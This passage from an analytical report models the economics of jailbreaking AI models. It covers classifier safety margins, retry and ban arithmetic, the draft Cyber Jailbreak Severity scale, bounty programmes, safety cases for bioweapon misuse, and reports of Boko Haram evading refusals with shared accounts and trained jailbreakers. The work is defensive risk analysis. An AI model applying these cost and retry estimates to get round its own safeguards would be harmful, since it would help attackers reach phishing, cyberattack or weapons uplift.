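Anthropic also doesn't say how many tries the weaker models needed, or whether it told them where to look. Suppose a run costs $1 on any model, and a jailbroken Fable 5 finds a certain flaw in half its runs while a weaker model finds it in one run out of 50. Finding the flaw would then cost $2 on average with Fable 5 and $50 with the weaker model. The difference hardly matters if the flaw is worth $1,000, but an attacker who searches thousands of little-used programs for flaws worth $20 each would profit only with Fable 5.

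### The safety margin

Much cybersecurity work is dual use, which means that it can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Aim to block all |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Aim to block all for now |
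| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Block some by mistake |

Anthropic deliberately blocks many low-risk requests, because a classifier that allowed every request that is probably harmless would also allow some harmful ones that look similar. The company calls this range of blocked low-risk requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

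A minor jailbreak gets only into the safety margin. Anthropic puts every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June, including Amazon's, in this category. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic usually considers its severity low to moderate. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the time, and the model's safeguards also held in FAR.AI's July test, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

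A success rate cannot distinguish these categories unless the test requests separate them. If a benchmark counts every request that the classifiers should block, a minor jailbreak could score 100% without unlocking anything dangerous. A wider safety margin makes such results more likely because the classifiers then block more harmless behaviour that researchers can unlock.

The margin also inconveniences honest users. When the classifiers block a request, Fable 5 hands it to the less capable Opus 4.8. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, gives a fallback rate of under 5% at launch. If the rate were 4% and one request in 10,000 were harmful, 399 of every 400 diverted requests would be harmless even if the classifiers caught every harmful one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes one such diversion, which happened when Fable 5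 was being used to look for research papers on jailbreaks.

### What "over 99%" means

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The table shows how much the exact figure matters to an attacker who keeps trying, assuming the tries are independent.

| Share of attempts blocked | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
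| 99% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

If each try cost $1.22, as GPT-5's smart-contract scans did, 300 tries would cost $366. That would be a modest expense for a hacker who expects to earn thousands of dollars.

The real risk from retries may be much lower. If the classifier always classifies the same text the same way, repeating a blocked request won't work, and the attacker has to reword it. Hundreds of blocked requests might also lead Anthropic to close the account. Anthropic also says that the outputs that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, attackers get usable outputs less often than unblocked ones.

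The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic trained the classifier to recognise that technique, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a different one would succeed. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how many more. Users had found the model too restrictive even before the shutdown, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

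If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is correct, this extra blocking prevented very little harm, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. The change may still have been worthwhile, because without it the government might have kept the whole model offline longer.

Safety margins can shrink again as classifiers improve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an update that made the biology classifier block far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch.

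### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CJS has five levels, which run from CJS-0 for a jailbreak of no severity up to CJS-4 for a critical one. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

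Graders score a jailbreak on four axes, each of which roughly corresponds to a quantity in the profit model.

| Axis | What it measures | Closest quantity in the profit model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Worth of an output (W), compared with that of a substitute |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the technique works on | Number of usable outputs (n) |
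| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Cost per usable output (a/p), plus labour |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the technique | Search cost (F) |

The graders add the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding makes sense if each point represents multiplying by a fixed factor, as on a logarithmic scale. A jailbreak that yields ten times as many outputs, each worth ten times as much, is worth 100 times as much in total, so the points for the number of outputs and the value of each should add.

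If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and works every time. This rule matches how the profit model treats substitutes.

Graders may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

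Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. In two examples, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model to find it that month, when no other tool could. In a third, someone uses a jailbreak to find it today. The model does the same thing in all three examples, but the first two jailbreaks rate as more severe. The third is rated CJS-0 because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero.

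The scale alone would not have settled the argument over Fable 5, because the two sides disagreed about what Amazon's technique unlocked, and only further tests could show who was right. The technique was CJS-0 if it unlocked only what Haiku 4.5 could already do, but it would have scored high on both capability gain and breadth if it unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5.

### How the success rate enters the score

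The success rate affects the score only indirectly, through the four axes. It mainly affects ease of weaponization, which is lower for a jailbreak that needs many retries. Unreliable answers also reduce the capability gain if only an expert can pick out the good ones.

How much retries matter depends on what the attack earns, which the scale doesn't measure directly. If a try costs $1.22 and the success rate falls from 50% to 0.5%, the cost of a usable output rises from $2.44 to $244. That increase reduces the profit on an exploit worth $1,847, the average in the GPT-5 study, by only 13%, but it turns the profit on an exploit worth $100 into a loss. A scale that deducted the same number of points in both cases would understate the danger of the first exploit or overstate the danger of the second.

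Graders can partly correct for this by raising the level when a single output is severe enough, even if the technique is unreliable. But that depends on their judgement, and a developer may be reluctant to give its own product a worse score.

Resilient Cyber's author expects the scale to repeat some failures of CVSS. CVSS scores describe how severe a flaw is in theory, without considering whether anybody exploits it or what the affected computer is used for. US government agencies recently stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines and adopted a method that gives more weight to such facts. Similarly, a jailbreak is much more dangerous on a model that controls a company's servers than on a customer-service chatbot. The author is a founding member of a competing project, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System.

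### When the score falls but the harm does not

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, so a jailbreak's severity score can fall without anybody fixing the jailbreak. If open-weight models trail by about half a year in cybersecurity, a jailbreak that is critical today could be CJS-0 next summer, even though its victims would lose just as much money. The floor doesn't prevent this, because it applies to a score that graders calculate with the tools available at the time.

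The rule works well for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. If a developer blocks something that every other model will do, attackers will use those models instead, and the developer's own model will be less useful to defenders. Anthropic argues that when many models can find the same flaw, defenders gain more than attackers because defenders can fix it.

The rule has a serious weakness as a measure of total danger. Suppose two companies' models can write a certain exploit, no other tool can, and jailbreaks for both are widely known. Neither jailbreak adds anything to what the other already allows, so both could be rated CJS-0, even though attackers would lose the ability entirely if both companies fixed their models. It makes sense to count an open-weight model as an existing tool, because nobody can withdraw it once people have downloaded it. It makes less sense to count a model such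 as GPT-5.5, which its developer can still change.

Graders could instead compare every jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed date. Scores would then not change as other models improved, but developers would eventually have to treat help that anyone can get for free as an emergency. A year before the shutdown, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described the choice of baseline as an open question.

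### Who does the grading

Developers currently grade jailbreaks of their own models. Gleave and Barton-Cooper support the new scale but argue that companies have an incentive to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. The floor does little to prevent this, because a developer who scores the capability gain as zero never has to consider the other axes.

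Companies can also dispute whether something is a jailbreak. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Amazon's technique would probably not qualify under that definition. In a later statement, Anthropic defined a jailbreak as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, with a separate category for minor ones. The later definition is more useful because it separates whether the safeguards failed from how much the failure matters.

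CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes. Three of the axes resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that a model carries out on its own. Adding depth would be useful for rating jailbreaks that could aid cyberattacks, which often take many steps.

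A government can be biased too. The officials who judged the danger during the shutdown were in a dispute with the company about its conduct. Gleave and Barton-Cooper prefer an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports from all developers, notify every affected company and publish statistics. Until one exists, they want researchers to be able to appeal to an outside expert, and companies to publish how often their leaders overrule that expert.

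Anthropic has since made reporting easier. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, and may also report it to other developers. Anthropic does not pay for submissions, and it reviews them itself.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style system. It rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The same three companies plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A shared standard would make it harder for one company to adopt a lenient scale, but the companies would still write the rules for grading their own models.

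## Safeguards against biological weapons

An attacker who wants a biological weapon to kill people expects no income, so the profit model gives no threshold and a developer cannot stop the attack by making it unprofitable. Money, skill, patience and fear of arrest still limit the attacker, but the price of queries hardly matters at about a cent per try.

A single biological attack could kill thousands of people or far more, so the developer has to estimate the danger before one happens. When a phishing campaign gets past a safeguard, some people lose money, but the developer can learn from it.

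### Expected deaths

A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected deaths per year = A × s × u × D

Nobody knows these quantities well, and all the values in the table are invented. The last column shows the effect of varying one input over its range while keeping the others at their middle values.

| Input | Middle value | Range | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people who seriously attempt an attack each year | 10 | 1 to 100 | 10 to 1,000 |
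| s: chance that each gets past the safeguards | 10% | 1% to 100% | 10 to 1,000 |
| u: added chance of carrying out the attack with the model's help | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 10 to 1,000 |
| D: deaths in a successful attack | 10,000 | 100 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 10,000 |

The middle values give 100 expected deaths per year, from about a 1% annual chance of an attack that succeeds because of the model and kills 10,000 people. Even at this level of risk, 90% of decades would pass without such an attack, so one attack-free decade would be weak evidence that the safeguards work.

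The added chance u is the chance of success with the model's help minus the chance without it. It is zero for an expert who would succeed without the model and for a beginner who would fail even with it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that novices with access to AI were considerably more likely to write a workable laboratory plan than novices with only the internet, but they would still have to do much more to turn a plan into a weapon.

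A jailbreak that makes answers worse also lowers u, because a beginner can't tell which answers are wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 study by Anthropic, tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other.

The developer has the most control over s. If it will accept H expected deaths per year, s can be at most H/(A × u × D). With the middle values and H = 1, this limit is 0.1%. If an attack could kill a million people, the limit is 0.001%.

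### Success before being caught

An attacker can retry, but each failure may end the attempt. The developer might ban the account or report the user to the police, or the attacker might give up. Let p again be the chance that one try succeeds, and let q be the chance that a failed try ends the attempt.

For an attacker who needs only one success, a try succeeds with probability p and ends the attempt with probability (1 − p)q. Otherwise, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), the attacker is back where they started and still has the same chance s of eventually succeeding. Therefore

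s = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)s

and solving for s gives

s = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

| Success rate per try (p) | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |

If failures never end the attempt, q is zero and an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. When p and q are both small, s depends almost entirely on their ratio, so making detection ten times as likely protects about as well as making jailbreaks ten times as rare. To keep s at 0.1%, a developer would need to hold the jailbreak success rate p to one in 100,000 if q is 1%, but only to one in 10,000 if q is 10%.

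Gray Swan measured a 2.9% jailbreak success rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in biology. At that rate, an attacker would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once before being stopped if q is 1%, and a 23% chance if q is 10%.

An attacker needs far more than one forbidden answer, though. Suppose the project takes ten answers and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting each one before being stopped. If every answer needs its own jailbreak, the chance of getting all ten is 0.1%. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker has to succeed only once, so the chance is 50%. *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first study of Anthropic's screening system, concentrates on universal jailbreaks for this reason. It argues that non-experts need reliable, detailed answers to most of their questions because they cannot check the science themselves.

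Developers can also respond to suspicious users without banning them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. If this cut a flagged user's success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 0.01%, their overall chance of success at q = 1% would fall from 9% to 1%. A wrongly flagged user would be refused some answers but would keep their account.

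### When a banned user returns

A ban ends the attempt only if the user stays away. If the user opens another account, the ban has cost them some time and money, and they start again with the same chance of success. By the retry formula, the chance that at least one of m accounts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^m

The table applies this to a success rate of 0.1% per try, where q is now the chance that a failed try leads to a ban.

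| Accounts | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 5 | 38% | 5% |
| 20 | 85% | 18% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Bans are therefore much more useful when new accounts are hard to get. A developer that checks identities might limit most attackers to one or two accounts, but one that asks only for an email address should expect a ban only to delay an attacker. An arrest ends the attempt, so reporting the most serious cases to the police may protect people more than many bans would.

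### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

For the 2025 study, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of them got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

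That version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. A more practical one blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%. But human testers had spent their thousands of hours on the stricter version, so their results were weak evidence about the practical one.

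Later testers broke the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares it with three newer systems, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper counts an attack as a serious flaw if it got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of the eight.

| System | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | Real requests refused |
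|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the flaws in the 2025 design were universal jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, and testers took 27 hours on average to find them. The second system had one, which took 100 hours to find. Bounty participants found none in the two-stage version, but outside experts did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Nobody found one in the final version.

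The final version costs so little to run because a simple check uses internal activity that the guarded model has already computed, and passes only about 5.5% of exchanges to a more expensive classifier. If the 2025 design added 23.7% to running costs, the final version would add less than 1%.

The final version's lower rate of flaws is less certain than its lower cost. If it were no more secure than the 2025 design, testers would have found an average of about 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also changed the payments and four of the questions between tests.

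One tester found the final version's only serious flaw in 30 hours, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. The total is a better guide to how long a typical participant would have to search, since most found nothing.

Detection could make such a search very risky. If each try has a one in 198,000 chance of success and each failure has a one in 10,000 chance of ending the search, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of finding the flaw before being stopped. Anthropic's testers had permission to search, so they had no reason to limit their attempts.

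The refusal rate limits how aggressively a developer can ban people. On a service with 100 million requests a day, a rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, makes 50,000 refusals a day, nearly all of them for innocent users. If one refusal in ten led to a ban, the developer would ban up to 5,000 people a day to stop perhaps ten attackers a year.

Waiting for repeated refusals would spare most of these people. If innocent users were refused at random, someone who sends 100 requests a month would have a 5% chance of at least one refusal but only about a 0.1% chance of two or more. But refusals are not random. Biologists are probably refused repeatedly, and they would need some way to prove what they do.

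### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The rise from 10 minutes to seven hours that Davies described was in the time they took to find one for biological misuse. The experts used an already public method for the 10-minute jailbreak but had to invent one for the seven-hour jailbreak. Their jailbreaks get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

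The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts, but it doesn't estimate how much longer. If a novice took 50 times as long, seven hours would become 350, or about nine weeks of full-time work. That might make many attackers give up, but probably not someone who has already decided to spend a year on a weapon.

Models' safeguards are unusually strong for biology. Davies reports that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours across different companies' latest models.

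Davies calls the time it takes to find a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". It depends on who does the testing, and his team gets better at finding jailbreaks as developers get better at blocking them. A model that takes seven hours to jailbreak today might have taken the same team much longer two years ago.

Developers also report how much computing they use to attack their own models. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. Somebody had still found a cyber jailbreak by August 2026, so the number of hours is mainly a measure of the company's effort.

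OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model gives no harmful answer in n attempts in a row by an attacker that adapts to its answers. This measure is closer to what the expected-harm calculation needs. The test excludes the classifiers that guard the model in everyday use, so the full system should be harder to jailbreak.

### What bounties reveal about the price

Several companies pay outsiders for universal jailbreaks in biology or related fields.

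| Programme | Top reward |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, first Constitutional Classifiers test | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, tests for *Constitutional Classifiers++* | $25,000 to $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | $50,000 |

Developers choose what rewards to offer, so a reward doesn't measure the cost of finding a jailbreak or its price on a black market. At $100 an hour, the 1,736 hours of testing on Anthropic's final version would be worth about $174,000, five times the highest reward. People may take part because they enjoy it, want the recognition or overestimate their chances.

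An unclaimed reward is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 only to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer all five questions. Someone with a 5% chance of winning could expect $1,250, which pays for about 12 hours at $100 an hour. If nobody wins, the jailbreak may take longer than that to find. An attacker could also accept less than the rules demand. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered only $10,000 to a team that needed several prompts to get its ten questions answered, but several prompts might serve an attacker as well as one.

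Rewards affect who gets a jailbreak once somebody has found it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* defines a novice attacker as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, and describes a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever a novice could afford them. A finder who wants money should prefer $50,000 from OpenAI to anything a novice can offer. But a finder could sell the same jailbreak to several people, and some finders publish them for free.

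Others can't claim the reward. According to OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), participants must apply and pass a selection.

### A safety case based on the attacker's time

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The one by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues turns the results of jailbreak tests into expected damage. It assumes that safeguards protect people by using up the attacker's time:

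risk = a × D × ∫ P(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful attempt. P(t) is the chance that an attacker has succeeded after working for time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers.

The developer first estimates P(t) for the model without safeguards. It then hires testers, gives them a set of harmful requests and records how long they take to get each one answered. If an attacker would make r requests at a rate of Q per day, and getting them past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days, then

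P with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = P without safeguards (r/Q)

Safeguards delay attackers, who still reach the same chance of success if they continue. Suppose an attacker without obstacles has a 1% chance of success after 50 days of work and no chance before that. Suppose also that half of attackers would continue for 50 days, but only 5% would continue for 150. Safeguards that add 100 days then cut the risk tenfold. With ten attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per successful attack, expected deaths fall from 500 to 50 a year. The developer then subtracts the deaths expected if the model did not exist.

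Bans also count as lost time. The testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds a penalty to their time whenever it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. That team can't try illegal methods, so experts have to adjust for them.

The argument also depends on the developer responding quickly, because someone who never intends an attack may find a universal jailbreak and publish it. If 10,000 hobbyists each had a 0.01% chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. In the paper's example simulation, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer that fixes the problem within one month stays below it. Clymer and his co-authors call the one-month period arbitrary and say they have no answer for attacks that take only a few days.

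Experts have to guess the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience, because there are too few known cases to measure them. If four inputs could each be ten times too high or too low, the result could be 10,000 times too high or too low. The paper describes its calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

The relative effect of the safeguards is more reliable. In the example, the tenfold reduction depends on the attackers' patience and the testers' times, and the developer can at least measure the times. The number of attempts and the deaths per attack don't affect it, since both are the same with and without safeguards. But whether a tenfold reduction is enough still depends on the guesses.

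The paper says that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can compensate by choosing the inputs cautiously. It assumes that attempts are independent, which is false if attackers share jailbreaks. It also assumes that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes, but a helpful model might also encourage more people to try.

The safety case covers only novices working alone, but experts may also benefit. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use biology tasks, although they still had to correct its judgement. An expert starts with a better chance of success and can spot wrong answers, so one expert who gets past the safeguards could matter more than many novices who do.

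### Boko Haram's use of AI

There is little public evidence about how people who seriously plan attacks deal with safeguards. The most detailed comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives a full account of her study, published in July 2026.

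Former members said that both main factions had set up units to query AI models for commanders. Foreign jihadists, some of them linked to Islamic State, provided laptops, accounts and training, including in jailbreaking. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session between 2023 and 2025. The units had paid subscriptions to several companies' models and used them for conventional weapons, planning and reviews of past attacks.

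The models sometimes refused, but interviewees described this as manageable because trained users could try another approach, ask the foreign trainers for help or switch to another account. Unlike the safety case's lone novice, such a group can afford many accounts, its members share what works, and the attempt can continue if one of them gets discouraged. Fear of arrest also deters fighters less in a region that the police don't control.

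AI may weaken another deterrent, the danger of handling weapons. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter said, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

The study is limited evidence about biological weapons. Some former members were open to using weapons that could cause mass casualties, but the only weapons the group used AI for were conventional ones. Juelich did not measure how much the models improved the group's abilities, and she doesn't claim that they made any attack possible. The accounts rely on memory, and most of the training they describe predates current safeguards. The strongest defences cover biology, so success with questions about conventional weapons is weak evidence of success with questions about biological ones.

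Other researchers expect slower change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and notes that many claims about it are based on worst cases instead of demonstrated use. The disagreement is mainly about u, the term in the expected-harm calculation for the added chance of carrying out an attack, and the interviews cannot settle it.

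The interviews are better evidence about s, the chance of getting past the safeguards. Juelich wants developers to test their models against trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back. A bounty programme that pays only the first winner gives each participant a reason to keep promising ideas secret. A more realistic test would give each member of a team several accounts, pay the team jointly and let it continue for months.

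## How the tolerable success rate differs from case to case

A scammer who sends one phishing email to 10,000 people can profit at a jailbreak success rate of one in 110,000. If the scammer instead needs a new email for each person, and sometimes loses an account after a refusal, they need a success rate of 87% to profit. Both calculations use the same query prices, click rates and payoffs.

For attackers who want money, the highest success rate a developer can tolerate is the break-even rate. For a biological weapon, it is the rate that keeps expected deaths within a chosen limit.

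### The cases side by side

In the table, (m) marks measured figures, including advertised prices and simulated thefts, and (a) marks assumed figures. Figures that combine the two have both letters.

| Case | Cost per attempt | People reached per output | Share who pay | Value or harm per success | Best substitute | Chance of being stopped | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy spam | 1¢ (a) | 348 million (m) | 1 in 12.4 million (m) | $49 (m, a) | Templates, almost free (m) | None (a) | 1 in 137,000 |
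| Phishing, one email for everyone | 1.2¢ (m) | 10,000 (a) | 1 in 950 (m, a) | $136 (a) | Open-weight model (m) | None (a) | 1 in 110,000 |
| Phishing, a new email for each person | 1.2¢ (m) | 1 (a) | 1 in 950 (m, a) | $136 (a) | Open-weight model (m) | 1 in 100 per refusal (a) | 87%, or 9% without bans |
| Romance scam | 1¢ (a) | 1 per 1,000 messages (a) | 1 in 10 (a) | $20,000 (a) | Trafficked workers (m) | 1 in 100 per refusal (a) | 29%, or 0.5% without bans |
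| One-person scam on a $60 resold subscription | 0.1¢ (m, a) | 1 (a) | 1 in 1,000 (a) | $50 (a) | Uncensored service, $47 a month (m) | Bans cost the scammer nothing (a) | 2% |
| Scanning unknown smart contracts | $1.22 (m) | 1 contract | 2 in 2,849 (m) | $1,847 (m) | Open-weight model (m) | None (a) | 94% |
| Attacking a contract known to be exploitable | $1.22 (m) | 1 contract | All (a) | $1,847 (m) | Open-weight model (m) | None (a) | 1 in 1,500 |
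| Best-of-N on GPT-4o | 0.05¢ (m) | – | – | Unknown | – | Unknown | Cannot be computed |
| Reusable cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 | $206 per search (m, a) | – | – | Unknown | – | Unknown | Cannot be computed |
| Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | – | – | Nothing extra, if Anthropic is right | Claude Haiku 4.5 (m) | Unknown | Cannot be computed |
| Biological weapon | 1¢ (a) | – | – | 10,000 deaths (a) | None (a) | 1 in 100 per refusal (a) | 1 in 100,000 |

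The rate for unknown smart contracts is the best supported, but it depends on only two finds. The Storm figure applies only to the botnet's owners, who paid nothing for delivery.

The Best-of-N and FAR.AI studies give no break-even rate because they measured the cost of getting an answer but not the earnings from it. A developer can still compare defences by cost per success, as Miah and colleagues do, but whether a higher cost stops an attacker depends on what the attacker earns. Their defence made each success 122 times as expensive against one attack. If that raised the cost from a tenth of a cent to about 12 cents, it would stop a scam that earns five cents per message but make no difference to a hacker who earns $1,847.

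The tolerable success rate for biological weapons comes entirely from invented inputs. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the danger from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm, but they found too little evidence for a numerical estimate in biology.

### What moves the rate

Reuse has the largest effect on the break-even success rate. Sending each phishing email to one person instead of 10,000 raises that rate from one in 110,000 to about one in 11. For smart contracts, prior knowledge lowers the rate, because a thief who knows which contract to attack doesn't pay for fruitless scans.

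Free retries push the rate towards zero unless refusals carry a risk, and bans cost almost nothing to an attacker with a stolen key.

When attackers have a cheap substitute for a jailbroken model, the break-even rate stays the same but matters less to victims, who might receive the same phishing email written by an open-weight model instead.

Long tasks raise the success rate that an attacker needs at each step. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. If safeguards permitted 99% of steps and the attacker couldn't retry, those success rates would fall to about 43% and 14%. If safeguards permitted 90% of steps, the rates would be about 2% and 0.7%.

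But real attackers can often try more than one route. If phishing and a software flaw each independently had a 30% chance of getting an attacker into a network, the chance that at least one worked would be 51%. A calculation that includes only one route therefore makes the attack look harder than it is.

### A procedure for setting a threshold

A developer can set a threshold in five steps.

1. **Choose the harm and the attacker.** One threshold for every field would be too strict for some harms and too lenient for others. Prices don't follow the danger either: Timm and colleagues estimate that a reusable jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $102 for chemical weapons and $206 for cyberattacks.
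2. **Choose the unit: an attempt, a request, a task or a campaign.** Timm and colleagues also sent requests ten times each without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 7 of 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear weapons. That is 19% per request, but only about 2% per attempt if the requests were equally hard.
3. **Estimate each input as a range.**
4. **Compute the break-even rate.** If the attacker doesn't want money, compute the rate that keeps expected harm within a limit.
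5. **Compare the harm that a lower rate would prevent with the cost of blocking harmless requests.**

Suppose a developer is considering a stronger classifier to stop criminals from extorting small companies. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that uses AI to carry out an extortion attack from start to finish for about $0.70 per run. By 2025, the average ransom had passed $2 million, and gangs were concentrating on prominent victims. At $0.70 per run, much smaller companies might also be worth attacking.

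The attackers in this example want money and cannot break in without a leading model. Each attempt is one run against one company, and it succeeds if the model finishes its work without refusing. A refused run costs as much as a completed one. All the values in the table except the $0.70 are assumptions. In the last column, one input changes at a time.

| Input | Middle value | Range | Break-even rate across the range |
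|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a run | $0.70 | $0.28 to $1.75 | 19% to 44% |
| Share of completed runs that bring a payment | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Never profitable, to 3% |
| Payment | $5,000 | $1,000 to $25,000 | 83% to 6% |
| Cost of lost accounts per refused run | $0.80 | $0 to $8 | 14% to 67% |

At the middle values, a completed run is worth $5, and the phishing example's formula with bans included gives a break-even rate of (0.70 + 0.80)/(5 + 0.80), or 26%. If a run takes 50 steps and the attacker can't retry, a 26% success rate per run means that about 97% of steps are permitted. A developer who compared a rate per step with a threshold per run would reach the wrong conclusion.

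The tolerable success rate depends most on the share of runs that bring a payment. At one end of that share's range the attack is never profitable, and at the other it is profitable at a success rate of 3%. Better evidence on how often victims pay would therefore help the developer more than a more precise estimate of the price per run.

All the inputs could also be wrong at once. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) handles this with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each input and records the results. A formula can replace the simulation in a simple case. Suppose the criminals use stolen accounts, so bans cost them nothing. Suppose also that each of the other three ranges has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

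| Success rate per run | Chance that the attack is profitable |
|---|---|
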